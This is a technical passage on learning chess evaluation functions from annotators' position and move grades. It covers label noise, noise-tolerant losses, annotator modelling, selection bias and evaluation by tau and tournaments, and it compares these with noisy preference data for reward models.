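The last fault is a symbol without a fixed meaning. The main example is "unclear", which books use in different ways and which the Crafty study left out. Gomboc and colleagues suggest that a later study could treat it as equal to some grades and different from the rest, depending on the source. In *Chess Informant*, where "unclear" probably means that neither side has a clear advantage, it could tie with =, ⩲ and ⩱ but rank below ± for White. That would recover some comparisons, but each book would need its own rule.

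### What pairing within a game removes

The Cuckoo study compares graded positions only within a game, which accounts for some annotators being more generous than others. An annotator who marks one position +− and another ± considers the first better, wherever they set their thresholds. Wirth and Fürnkranz conclude that differences in scale cannot have harmed their results, as long as each annotator is self-consistent.

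That condition addresses differences in how annotators use symbols, but not plain errors, changes of standard during a game, or differences of opinion. If one annotator values a pair of bishops highly and another does not, their comparisons never involve the same two positions, but the learner has to fit both with one set of weights. The resulting compromise may describe neither annotator's opinion.

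### How one error spreads

Suppose that a game has $m$ graded positions and that the annotator types −+ for a position that is winning for White. If the other grades all lie between these two, every comparison that involves the position comes out backwards. That is $m-1$ comparisons out of $m(m-1)/2$, a share of

$$\frac{m-1}{m(m-1)/2} = \frac{2}{m}.$$

With ten graded positions, one slip reverses 9 of the 45 comparisons. With four, it reverses half of them.

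Smaller errors do less harm. If the annotator marks a position = when it should be ⩲, the program loses its comparisons with the other = positions and adds unwarranted ones with the ⩲ positions, but it reverses none. An error of two steps can reverse comparisons, because a position marked = instead of ± will rank below every ⩲ position in the game.

Pairing positions across games means that one error affects more comparisons, but they make up a smaller share of the total. In the Crafty study, a misjudged position could corrupt up to 649,697 comparisons, or about three in every million. The proportion of positions with wrong grades therefore matters more than any single error. If 5 per cent of positions have wrong grades, nearly 10 per cent of all pairs contain at least one of them.

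In the game with ten positions, a single mistake caused all nine reversed comparisons. The usual objectives add a separate penalty for each comparison, as if the annotator had made nine independent mistakes. One correction is to give each comparison from a game with $m$ graded positions a weight of $1/(m-1)$, so that the comparisons involving any one position have a total weight of at most 1. A game's influence would then grow roughly in proportion to $m$. Anyone estimating how much the utility function's fitted weights depend on chance should also resample whole games, because a random sample of comparisons can contain the same mistake many times.

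### A contradiction rate below 0.2 per cent

For the first Cuckoo experiments, which used move symbols, Wirth and Fürnkranz combined different annotators' notes on the same position, expecting the annotators to agree on which of two moves was better. Their tests supported this, as fewer than 0.2 per cent of the preferences directly contradicted each other, which would be at most about 380 of the 190,143 comparisons.

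The low rate of contradictions is encouraging, but it may overstate how well annotators agree. Two annotators can contradict each other only if both have marked the same two moves in the same position, and most positions after the opening occur in only one game. If one comparison in fifty had a second opinion, an overall rate of 0.2 per cent would mean that one in ten second opinions disagreed with the first. Wirth and Fürnkranz do not report how many comparisons overlapped. Their program also ignored moves with conflicting symbols, and if they counted contradictions after that step, the filter had already removed most of them.

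Annotators can also agree on a wrong judgement, because they read the same opening books and may consult the same programs. The figure is best read as showing that annotators seldom reversed each other's verdicts where their work overlapped.

Even when annotations don't contradict each other, the program's features may be unable to explain them. Suppose one annotator prefers a position with an extra unit of material to one with a safer king, which gives a feature difference of (1, −1). In another game, an annotator prefers the safer king, which gives (−1, 1). Both may be right, because only the second game has queens on the board. The four positions are all different, so the judgements do not directly contradict each other, but no weights on these two features can satisfy both. Wirth and Fürnkranz allow for this when they note that features may still be valued differently in different subsets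 of the data. This was probably a much larger problem for them than direct contradiction, since their classifiers correctly predicted only 65 to 69 per cent of the comparisons.

### How noisy human preferences are

Chatbot developers have studied label noise more than chess programmers have. They collect choices between two replies to the same prompt and use them to fit a reward model, which is a utility function for replies. They usually minimize the logistic loss on the difference between the two replies' scores. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes such data as noisy, diverse in origin and often labelled by language models instead of people.

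Estimates of the noise vary enormously. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives these figures for four public collections:

| Collection | Source of labels | Comparisons | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

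If 47.8 per cent of the labels were wrong, the last collection would be little better than coin tosses. Such figures need caution because nobody has a list of the true preferences, so any estimate must rely on another standard that may itself be wrong. The same paper points out that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so a single error rate for a whole collection is a simplification. Chess annotators likewise probably confuse ± with ⩲ more often than +− with −+.

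The kind of noise can matter as much as the amount. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels, which resemble position symbols more closely than better-or-worse choices do. In one test, the researchers deliberately corrupted the training labels and measured how often the model preferred the better of two replies on RewardBench, a standard test set where guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.843 without added noise and stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 at every level of noise when they shifted the labels systematically. Replacing labels at random lowered the score more, to 0.532 when all the labels were random.

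Systematic shifts roughly match what generous and strict annotators produce, while random labels are closer to plain error. The experiment therefore suggests that plain error is the greater danger for a method built on graded labels. Noise also affected some judgements less than others. On questions of safety, the score was at least 0.743 in every condition except fully random labels. But these figures cover only one method, so they do not show that it handles noise better than a simpler one would.

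Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a benchmark in which a simulated expert compares two stretches of behaviour and sometimes mistakenly gives the opposite answer. Two leading earlier methods, one of them by Christiano and colleagues, performed well only when the expert made no errors, and did significantly worse when its answers were more random.

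### Models of a fallible expert

A noise model states how likely an expert is to prefer A to B when the difference in utility is $d = U(A) - U(B)$. The survey by Wirth and colleagues lists several that researchers have used:

| Model | Probability that the expert prefers A |
|---|---|
| Probit | $\Phi\!\left(d/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)\right)$ |
| Logistic | $1/(1+e^{-bd})$ |
| 0/1 | 1 if $d>0$, otherwise 0 |
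| Mixture | $\frac{n-1}{n}\times$ the 0/1 model $+\ \frac1n\times$ the logistic model |

The symbol $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, $b$ sets the steepness of the logistic curve, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. (The survey prints the inequality in the 0/1 model the other way round, which would make the wrong answer certain.)

The probit model assumes that the expert perceives each utility with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$, then picks the option that seems better. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, which gives the formula in the table. The logistic curve has nearly the same shape in the middle but levels off more slowly at the ends, so it gives gross errors a higher probability.

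The 0/1 model assumes that the expert never errs. If a set of weights disagrees with the expert on even one comparison, the model assigns that comparison probability zero and rules out the weights. With real annotations, this would usually rule out every set of weights.

The mixture avoids this by giving a small share to the logistic model, but it still penalizes misordered pairs heavily. A misordered pair has the logistic probability divided by $n$, so its loss is the logistic loss plus $\ln n$. With five million comparisons, that adds about 15 for every misordered pair, whether the pair is nearly right or badly wrong. The mixture therefore nearly counts misordered pairs, and uses the size of the differences mainly to break ties.

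The survey also includes a piecewise linear model, in which the expert always answers correctly if the difference exceeds some threshold and becomes less reliable below it. The threshold is unknown, so the model averages over all values up to a maximum. This model also rules out errors on differences larger than the maximum.

### One comparison that is badly wrong

In all these models, errors become less likely as the difference in utility grows. This fits an annotator who has trouble with close calls, but not one who types the wrong symbol, since typos are as likely in a won position as in an equal one.

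To allow for such slips, one can assume that each label has a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. With logistic judgement otherwise, the probability of the recorded preference is

$$P(A \succ B) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + \varepsilon\,\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is less than a half, this probability never falls below $\varepsilon$, so the loss never exceeds $-\ln\varepsilon$, however wrong the comparison looks.

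Suppose an annotator labels A as better than B, but the fitted utility of A is 8 lower than that of B. The hinge loss is $1-(-8) = 9$ and the logistic loss is about 8. A probit model scaled to match the logistic curve in the middle gives a loss of nearly 14. If the model allows for a 10 per cent chance that the label is reversed, the loss is only about 2.3, or $-\ln 0.1$.

The slope of the loss matters even more than its height, because it determines how hard the comparison pulls on the weights. The table compares the logistic loss with and without a 10 per cent chance of reversal:

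| Difference $d$ | Logistic loss | Loss with 10% reversals | Logistic pull | Pull with 10% reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| −8 | 8.00 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

Under the ordinary logistic loss, a comparison's pull on the learned utilities approaches 1 as the error grows, while under the hinge loss it is 1 for every misordered pair. If the loss allows for reversed labels, the pull is strongest for moderate errors and almost disappears for extreme ones. At a margin of −8, the learner in effect treats the comparison as an annotator's mistake and gives it almost no weight.

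A learner that discounts judgements that conflict with its current weights may discount correct ones. A grandmaster might mark a position ± although White has given up a rook for a knight, because he sees that Black's king cannot escape. If the current weights depend mostly on material, this comparison looks like a typing error, and the learner discounts it. Yet correct but surprising judgements could teach a program the most. The danger is greatest early in training, when poor weights make many sound judgements look wrong, and it persists if the program has no feature for what the annotator saw. Discounting also makes the loss non-convex, so the result can depend on the starting weights.

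### Losses that correct for reversed labels

Hoki and Kaneko's penalty for shogi moves has a similar upper limit, and it has another useful property. If $T(d)$ is the penalty for a difference $d$, then $T(d) + T(-d) = 1$. Suppose that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. The average penalty for a pair is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,T(d) + \varepsilon\,T(-d) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,T(d) + \varepsilon.$$

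If $\varepsilon$ is below a half, this is smallest wherever $T(d)$ is smallest, so with enough data the reversals do not change which weights are best. Counting misordered pairs has the same symmetry, which helps explain why tau is robust to random errors. Neither result holds if errors are more common for some kinds of comparison than for others.

Losses with this property are called symmetric, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies them to reward models. One test uses pictures of handwritten digits, where each picture's true utility is its digit. The simulated judge follows the logistic model, so it prefers a 2 to a 1 with probability 0.73. The researchers then reverse between 10 and 40 per cent of the labels. At 40 per cent, the 2 wins only about 55 per cent of the time, so a learner needs far more comparisons to detect the difference.

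One can also correct an ordinary loss for a known error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If $L(d)$ is the usual loss, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(d) - \varepsilon\,L(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This corrected loss has the right average, but it does not discount extreme comparisons. With the logistic loss and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the mislabelled comparison at −8 now has a loss of 9 instead of 8, and a correctly labelled comparison at +8 has a loss of −1. Nine such correct comparisons and the mislabelled one sum to almost zero, as ten correct ones would without the correction. The correction therefore works over a large sample if the assumed error rate is accurate, but a single bad label still has its full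 effect. At an error rate of one half, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information. The guide's range of 5 to 20 per cent for most real error rates is hard to reconcile with the estimates of 39 and 48 per cent for two of the collections above.

### Dropping conflicts and merging grades

A simpler approach is to change the data before fitting, most easily by dropping conflicting judgements, as the Cuckoo study did when a move had incompatible symbols. If each remaining move in a position has only one symbol, those symbols cannot produce contradictions or cycles. But dropping conflicts discards information that could help estimate how close two moves are when fitting with the logistic loss.

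Dropping conflicts also misses errors that no second annotator contradicts. Finding these errors requires comparing the labels with something else. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 ways to clean preference data for language models. These methods use another language model, reward models or rules of thumb to identify suspect comparisons, then either delete or reverse them. Reversing is riskier, because reversing a correct comparison adds an error, while deleting it only loses one example. Both share the drawback of the tolerant losses, since the judgements most likely to look suspect include those that are surprising but true.

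Merging neighbouring grades deals with annotators who draw the line between them in different places. If ± and +− become one grade, it no longer matters where each annotator thinks a decisive advantage begins. Gomboc and colleagues mention merging as an option for fine-grained assessments, partly to save computation. By their counts for seven grades, combining ± with +−, and ∓ with −+, would remove about 25 billion of the Crafty study's 176 billion comparisons, or 14 per cent. Ignoring every pair whose grades are only one step apart would remove 29 per cent, but it would prevent any single-step error from putting a wrong comparison into the data.

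Merging grades helps less when all comparisons come from within one game, because the pairing has already removed the differences in thresholds between annotators. Only each annotator's wavering between neighbouring grades is left.

### Weighting and modelling annotators

A learner can give doubtful judgements less weight instead of discarding them. Gomboc and colleagues describe a weighted form of tau in which a position with weight 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the collection. They intended the weights mainly for grades with few examples, but weights could also favour positions from careful annotators, since, as they note, some annotators are known to be much more diligent than others. They did not test unequal weights thoroughly.

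Reputation is a rough guide, so several methods estimate reliability from the data. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) discusses Crowd-BT, a 2013 model that extends Bradley–Terry to annotators of different quality. It mixes two Bradley–Terry models, one with the true utilities and one with the utilities negated, which is equivalent to giving each annotator their own probability of reversing a label. If that probability is one half, the annotator's labels carry no information, but if it is higher, the annotator is wrong more often than right and the learner can invert the labels.

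Other models in the same paper give each annotator a level of competence, which determines how sharply they distinguish between utilities. In these models, annotators make fewer mistakes as the difference in utility grows. For example, if a weak annotator's competence halves every difference in a logistic model, they prefer the better position 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 2 and 98 per cent of the time when it is 8. By contrast, an annotator who reverses one label in ten can never be right more than 90 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice. Grandmasters probably misjudge positions less often as the difference grows, but probably make typing errors at the same rate whatever the difference.

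*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) models each annotator in more detail, using a table of how often they give each possible label for each true answer. The method alternates between estimating the true answers from the current tables and re-estimating the tables from those answers. An annotator's reliability is the average of the table entries for correct labels. Because the method estimates the answers and the tables together, it does not unfairly penalise an annotator who happened to get the hard cases. It leaves out comparisons it predicts to be ties.

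A seven-by-seven table could describe a chess annotator who often writes +− where ± is correct. However, estimating the table would require several annotators to grade the same positions, which happens mostly in the opening. One could instead compare each annotator with the learned utility function, but this would give more weight to annotators who already agree with it, and a strong player with unusual but sound opinions would lose influence.

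*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ in their preferences, rather than just their error rates, pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal the hidden types in the group. For example, suppose half of one group ranks three positions A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second group half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. If each person compares only one pair, both groups split evenly on every pair, so the comparisons cannot distinguish the groups. According to the result, distinguishing them requires rankings of three or more options.

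In an annotated game, one person usually grades several positions. This is an advantage because the grades, kept together, rank those positions, although with ties. A learner loses this ranking if it splits the grades into anonymous comparisons and mixes them with everyone else's.

### Re-checking the largest disagreements

None of these methods can distinguish a mistaken judgement from an insightful one when both look equally improbable, but a strong player or a long computer analysis often can. Gomboc and colleagues suggested examining the positions where human and program disagree most. They expected this to uncover some labelling errors, but were more interested in positions where the human was right, because these could reveal features that Crafty's evaluation lacked.

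They did not expect correcting the labels to change the tuned weights much. Correcting the label of one of $m$ positions can change tau by at most $4/m$, which is about 0.0001 for their sample of 32,768 positions. Corrections should matter more with the hinge loss, which has no upper limit.

A tolerant loss makes this work easier to organise. When the comparisons that it has almost entirely discounted are sorted by position, many of them often turn out to come from a single grade. By checking that grade, a reviewer can settle up to $m-1$ comparisons. If the grade was wrong, the reviewer corrects it. If it was right, the reviewer can exempt it from the discount, and the programmer has to work out whether the weights are wrong or a feature is missing.

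## Making up for positions that annotators leave out

Annotations can mislead a learner even when they are all correct, because annotators choose which positions to grade. They write for people who know the game, so they concentrate on positions where it is hard to tell who stands better and tend to leave out obvious ones, such as those where a player has lost a queen for nothing.

A program starts without the information that losing the queen is usually bad, and it needs this information constantly because its searches include moves that give the queen away. Its evaluation function has to score the resulting positions, so it scores many that no strong player would allow and no annotator would bother to grade.

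### How selection can make material look cheap

Grading only some positions does not make any comparison wrong. It does harm when the annotator sees something that the program has no feature for. Suppose that the value of a position for White, in pawns, is

$$V = 3m + a,$$

where $m$ is the number of knights he is ahead and $a$ is what his attack on the black king is worth. The program has a feature for $m$ but none for $a$.

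| Position | $m$ | $a$ | $V$ | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: level material, no attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | = |
| B: knight sacrificed for an attack | −1 | 4 | 1 | ± |
| C: knight lost for nothing | −1 | 0 | −3 | none |

The annotator grades A and B correctly but leaves out C because it is obvious. This gives only one comparison, B ≻ A. The only difference the program can detect is that White has one knight fewer in B, so it learns that White should prefer fewer knights. A grade for C would add the comparison A ≻ C, which is evidence for the opposite preference. In the positions that a program searches, players lose knights for nothing far more often than they sacrifice them soundly, so a representative sample would contain many more comparisons like A ≻ C.

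The functions learned in the Cuckoo study did undervalue material. Wirth and Fürnkranz suspected that the annotators' preference for "interesting" positions caused this, and designed an experiment to test it.

### Removing pieces from lost positions

For every position with a decisive grade, they made a copy and removed a random piece from the losing side, sparing the king and the pawns. If Black is lost with a queen, a rook and a knight, for example, each of the three is equally likely to be removed. A player who is already lost should be even worse off with one piece fewer, so the program could rank the copy against the original without an annotator. Comparing the two gives unusually clean information about material, because almost everything else on the board is the same.

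The copies increased the number of comparisons by 60 to 70 per cent:

| Share of games used | Comparisons from position symbols | Added by removing pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 million | 0.34 million |
| 25% | 1.26 million | 0.85 million |
| 50% | 2.53 million | 1.71 million |
| 100% | 5.05 million | 3.41 million |

In a tournament with 100 games per pairing, the functions trained on the enlarged sets beat all the others at every size. Their weights were better too. But the functions stopped improving once they had a quarter of the data, and none played as well as the original Cuckoo, so more comparisons of the same kind would probably not have brought them to its level.

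The experiment shows that the learner lacked information about material. It is weaker evidence that selective annotation was the reason, since comparisons that reward material would help regardless of why the weight for material was too low. The Crafty study gives some reason to doubt that explanation, because its weights for a bishop and a knight rose from 50 to sensible values on annotations alone. Gomboc and colleagues found in trials that the weights for the rook and queen rose even faster. The study's annotations came from *Chess Informant*, whose annotators were presumably just as selective as those of the ChessBase collection.

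Two differences in method may explain the contrast. The Crafty study compared positions across games, so a position with an extra piece was compared with thousands of level ones. It also searched ahead before scoring, so the score could reflect some of what a sacrifice achieved even without a feature for it. A program can evidently learn from annotations what pieces are worth, and part of Cuckoo's trouble may come from how the Cuckoo study used them.

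Wirth and Fürnkranz also tried adding the final positions of games that ended in resignation. They ranked these beyond the decisive grades, reasoning that a position must be hopeless if a player resigns, and used rough rules to exclude games that had ended for other reasons, such as a player running out of time. The new comparisons brought no further improvement. In the text, they report about 5 per cent more comparisons, but their table lists 0.48 million new ones, which is nearly 10 per cent of the original 5.05 million. The 5 per cent figure is roughly right if the base includes the comparisons from removed pieces.

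That may also be why the resignations did not help, since removing pieces had already supplied the extreme cases. Another possible reason is that strong players often resign before they lose any material. If a player resigns because he sees an unstoppable checkmate, the material may still be level, and the program's features may not show what was wrong with his position.

### What the Chess Informant positions contain

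The Crafty study's 649,698 positions come from the first 85 volumes of *Chess Informant*, which cover important games from January 1966 to September 2002. Gomboc and colleagues counted them by grade and by whose turn it was. The last column gives the share of positions in which the favoured player had just moved:

| Grade | Black to move | White to move | Total | Favoured player just moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
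| +− | 153,182 | 1,720 | 154,902 | 99% |
| ± | 123,261 | 6,513 | 129,774 | 95% |
| ⩲ | 65,965 | 15,543 | 81,508 | 81% |
| = | 35,341 | 72,737 | 108,078 | – |
| ⩱ | 5,205 | 32,775 | 37,980 | 86% |
| ∓ | 2,522 | 55,742 | 58,264 | 96% |
| −+ | 889 | 78,303 | 79,192 | 99% |

(The published total for ± is 130,134, but the row adds up to 129,774, and only that figure makes the column add up to 649,698.)

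Positions that favour White outnumber those that favour Black by more than two to one, and four times as many positions are marked +− as ⩱. Decisive grades make up 36 per cent of the collection, so annotators do not avoid clear advantages altogether. But Hartmann estimates that a decisive advantage begins at about a pawn and a half, and the table does not show how many of these positions were hopeless.

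Whose turn it is predicts the grade well. By the counts above, a rule that ignores the board and always rates a position with Black to move as better for White puts 94 billion pairs in the right order and 2.6 billion in the wrong one, and the rest are ties. Its tau is 0.43, while Crafty reached only 0.41 on the same positions when it searched three moves ahead. A learner that maximises tau can therefore raise it a lot with any combination of weights that penalises having the move, although in chess having the move is usually a small advantage.

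### Two weights that drifted together

Gomboc and colleagues' random sample had the same imbalances as the whole collection. When they started the tuning from Crafty's default weights instead of from 50, these imbalances distorted two of the eleven weights, while the other nine stayed at normal values. Both distorted weights concerned king safety. The one that scales its overall importance rose from 100 to 362, and the one that makes the program treat its own king differently from its opponent's fell from −40 to −132. Together, they made Crafty give a great deal of weight to its own king's safety and none to the enemy king's.

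Tau rose from 0.42 to 0.51 during this run, but the program got worse. After 25 rounds of tuning it scored 51 per cent against the default Crafty in a 60-game match, and after 125 rounds it scored 34 per cent. The two king-safety weights drifted in much the same way when tuned alone. When Gomboc and colleagues held these two constant and tuned the other nine, the program played about as well as the default.

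In their conference paper, Gomboc, Marsland and Buro reported the drift but could not explain it. The later journal article attributes it to the uneven distribution of grades. Tau counts every pair equally, so a learner can raise it by getting more pairs right among the common grades at the expense of the rare ones.

The imbalance in whose turn it is offers a more specific explanation. Crafty presumably treats the side to move as its own when it scores a training position. If it counts the dangers to that side's king and ignores those to the other king, it will tend to give the player to move a lower score. The two weights together could then have acted as a penalty for being on move, which would improve the fit to the data. This would be an example of a problem that AI Factory (2012), a developer of game programs, describes from experience, in which a tuned weight may take a bad value to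 compensate for a missing or defective term.

For the next run, Gomboc and colleagues drew a sample with 2,341 positions for each combination of grade and side to move, or 32,774 in all. The two weights no longer drifted together, and tau hardly rose, which suggests that most of the earlier gain had come from the imbalance. Over 3,200 rounds, the program played sixteen matches against the default and averaged 48 per cent. It scored only 37 per cent in one match, nearly as bad as the worst result of the earlier run, though a single poor result in that many short matches could be chance.

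The sample balanced the grades and the side to move at the same time, so we cannot tell from the run which imbalance had caused the drift. Gomboc and colleagues also cut the search from 16,384 positions per score to 1,024 to make time for more rounds. Two further runs, each balancing only one property and leaving the search limit unchanged, would have separated these explanations.

### Choosing a remedy

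Before choosing a remedy, one needs to know what is missing. One can count how often each feature differs between the compared positions, as Wirth and Fürnkranz did for castling, and by how much, then do the same for the positions that the program scores during its searches. If differences of nine pawns are common in the searches but almost absent from the comparisons, the learner has to extrapolate to estimate how bad it is to be a queen down.

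Balanced sampling assumes that the collection has enough positions of every kind, and that the rare ones are typical of their kind. Neither was certain in the Crafty study. Only 889 positions marked −+ had Black to move, so Gomboc and colleagues had to construct at least 1,452 more. They took −+ positions with White to move, had Crafty search over four million positions for White's best move, and played it. They acknowledge that some of these moves may have been mistakes that changed the grade. Tuning again without the constructed positions would show whether this matters. One can also test the sample with rules that should have no predictive power. On a perfectly balanced sample, the rule about whose turn it is has a tau of zero, and a rule based on the volume that a position came from should do no better.

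Weighting keeps every position and makes the rare ones count for more. Gomboc and colleagues considered weighting each position in inverse proportion to the frequency of its grade, but preferred to learn from more positions. Weighting by grade alone would also have left 99 per cent of the weight for +− on positions with Black to move. Correcting the imbalances in both grade and side to move would require counting a −+ position with Black to move about 172 times as much as a +− position with Black to move. Their random sample probably contained only about 45 of these rare positions, so a few wrong grades among them could have distorted the result. If leaving out a handful of the most heavily weighted positions noticeably changes the learned weights, the result depends on too few examples.

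Neither method can supply a kind of position that nobody graded, but a programmer can create such positions artificially if they know how the positions should rank. Removing a piece nearly always makes a lost position worse. However, if the piece was the only one that could still move, removing it may produce stalemate, which is a draw. If it stood between a rook and the enemy king, removing it may create an illegal position. A long search from both the original and the altered position would expose most such cases. The method also provides information only about what the programmer thought to vary. The Cuckoo study, for instance, never removed pawns, so its altered positions provide little direct information about them.

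Self-play avoids the need to rank artificial positions in advance. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) describes a chess program that learned the game this way. According to Popular Science's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Computer Chess Beyond Brute Force*, Lai took five million positions from games by people and computers and played random legal moves in each to create training positions. Random moves are often blunders, so many of these positions should be ones that strong players avoid. The program then learned how good the positions were by playing them out against itself.

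There is also evidence that self-play can teach a program the value of material, which Cuckoo had not learned well from annotations. Beal and Smith, whose work Gomboc and colleagues describe, used temporal-difference learning to find piece values for a program that considered only material. With the values from each of five separate runs, the program won a match against an opponent using conventional textbook values.

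Self-play relies on the program reaching instructive positions and punishing its own mistakes there. If both sides share a blind spot, neither will exploit it. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver's program KnightCap learned from online games against people and rose from beginner to strong master. They credited this partly to stronger opponents, who exploited its mistakes and forced it into positions it would not have explored by itself. Matches against programs that took no part in the training can reveal a shared blind spot, but more self-play may not.

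Wirth and Fürnkranz conclude that annotations should be combined with self-play, but they leave open which should come first. Utgoff and Clouse had found that combining temporal-difference learning with learning from preferences between states worked better than either did alone, though only on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. KnightCap's progress suggests learning the values of the pieces first, since its developers partly attributed that progress to sensible initial values for material. A program could learn these values from its own games and then use annotations for the finer judgements that annotators write about.

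## Testing the learned function

Researchers test a learned utility function in three ways. They can hold back some of the experts' comparisons from training and count how many the function orders correctly. They can measure how well its ranking of a whole collection of positions agrees with the experts' grades, usually with Kendall's tau. Or they can build the function into a program and have it play against a reference program. Only games measure playing strength, but they take a long time and chance strongly affects the score. The other two tests are quick and statistically precise, but they measure agreement with the experts.

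### Comparisons held back from training

Choosing the test comparisons at random is simplest, but it makes the test too easy. Suppose an annotator marks positions P1, P2 and P3 from one game as =, ± and +−, giving the comparisons P2 ≻ P1, P3 ≻ P2 and P3 ≻ P1. If the first two are in the training set and the third is in the test set, any utility function that fits the training set also passes the test. An annotator's mistake can also affect comparisons in both sets, and a function that has learned the mistake is then marked correct for reproducing it.

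In thoroughly annotated games, nearly every position in the test set will also be in the training set if the comparisons are split at random. In a game with forty graded positions, for example, each position takes part in up to 39 comparisons, and only about a tenth of these go into the test set if a tenth of all comparisons are held out. A weighted sum with sixteen weights gains little from this overlap because it cannot memorise positions, but a random forest or a neural network can memorise them and score higher on the test set as a result.

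The remedy is to put all of a game's comparisons in the same set. Games that share graded positions should also stay together, for instance when two annotators have worked on the same game. Comparisons of moves, which the Cuckoo study pooled across games, should stay together if they start from the same position.

In 2012, Wirth and Fürnkranz measured accuracy on their move comparisons by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the comparisons into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test:

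| Method | Comparisons ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 68.7% |
| Random forest | 68.6% |
| Pegasos (another algorithm for training support vector machines) | 66.5% |
| Cuckoo's original weights | 66.2% |
| Ranking SVM | 65.1% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. With about 190,000 comparisons, chance would shift a score by only about 0.2 points either way, so the original weights really did agree with the annotators slightly more often than the ranking SVM's weights did, although nobody had fitted the original weights to the annotations. Pegasos's lead over the ranking SVM suggests that the algorithm or its settings caused some of the shortfall. The neural network's lead is harder to interpret because Wirth and Fürnkranz do not say whether they kept comparisons from the same position together.

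Accuracy also depends on how many easy pairs the test contains, so a figure means little without a description of the comparisons used. In his dissertation, Wirth found that Cuckoo's original weights ordered 61 per cent of pairs correctly when one position was marked ⩲ and the other ⩱, and 83 per cent when one was marked +− and the other −+. The average was 70 per cent, and it rose to 82 per cent when he added comparisons made by removing pieces from lost positions.

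### The Cuckoo tournaments

For their 2012 tournament, Wirth and Fürnkranz trained functions on 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the move comparisons. These six players met each other, the original Cuckoo and a player with random weights. Each pair played 100 games, with five minutes on the clock and no extra time per move. Wirth and Fürnkranz held the tournament three times, with new random samples for the smaller training sets, and averaged the results:

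| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Original Cuckoo | 2966 ± 43 |
| Learned functions (read from a chart) | about 2520 to 2640 |
| Random weights | 2332 ± 32 |

These ratings have meaning only within the tournament. Wirth and Fürnkranz used a base value of 2600 because Cuckoo had that rating on a public list, but the original Cuckoo was rated 2966 in the tournament because most of its opponents were much weaker. The differences between ratings are more informative. The original function led the learned ones by at least 326 points, and a lead of that size corresponds to a score of about 87 per cent under the Elo formula.

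The learned functions clearly beat the random player and generally improved with more data, so the annotations contained useful information. But the random player was a weak opponent. It drew new weights every time it evaluated a position, so it could not compare two positions by the same standard. A function that counted only material would have been a more demanding baseline.

A gap of about one point in accuracy goes with a gap of more than 300 Elo points. This can happen because a fault that affects few of the test comparisons can decide many games. Accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, and the pairs come only from positions that annotators chose to grade. In play, a program meets other positions, and its own moves help determine which ones. Minimax selects the move with the best score, so a program that overrates threats and underrates material will choose lines in which it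 gives up material to make threats.

In 2014, Wirth and Fürnkranz added the position comparisons and changed the design. They divided the games into separate parts, such as quarters, and trained a function on each. The player for that training size picked one of these functions at random before every game, so its rating did not depend on a single lucky sample. The players had two seconds per move, and each pair again played 100 games.

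Functions trained on position comparisons were clearly stronger than those trained on move comparisons, and training on both together did not improve them further. With position comparisons, functions trained on 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the games differed only slightly in strength.

The tournament does not show that a position comparison is more useful than a move comparison, because even the smallest set of position comparisons contained half a million, while the largest set of move comparisons contained 190,000. Wirth and Fürnkranz concluded that the move comparisons "just add more of the same information". A fairer test would have matched the function trained on move comparisons against one trained on 190,000 position comparisons.

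All the learned functions still lost to the original Cuckoo. In a final tournament that Wirth reports, the best function with sixteen weights beat the best one with 650 and came closer to the original's strength than the 2012 functions had. The larger function lacked Cuckoo's separate endgame evaluation, so bad weights may not explain all of its losses.

### Tau at different search depths

In the Crafty study, the main evidence that tau goes with good play is its rise as the program searches deeper. Gomboc and colleagues measured this on the whole collection, without changing Crafty's weights:

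| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Crafty ordered 63 per cent of the untied pairs correctly at depth 1 and 88 per cent at depth 10. Tau rose more at even depths than at odd ones, and Gomboc and colleagues point out that a chess program also does relatively more work to reach an even depth. This correspondence makes it more credible that tau follows the quality of the program's judgement.

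The published counts contain a small error that makes the totals too high from depth 2 to depth 7. At depth 7, the concordant and discordant pairs add up to 180.5 billion, but only about 175.9 billion pairs have different grades. Gomboc and colleagues first published the values up to depth 7 in their conference paper. The values for greater depths, which they added in the 2005 journal version, do not have the problem. The excess could change tau by at most about 0.02, too little to affect the trend.

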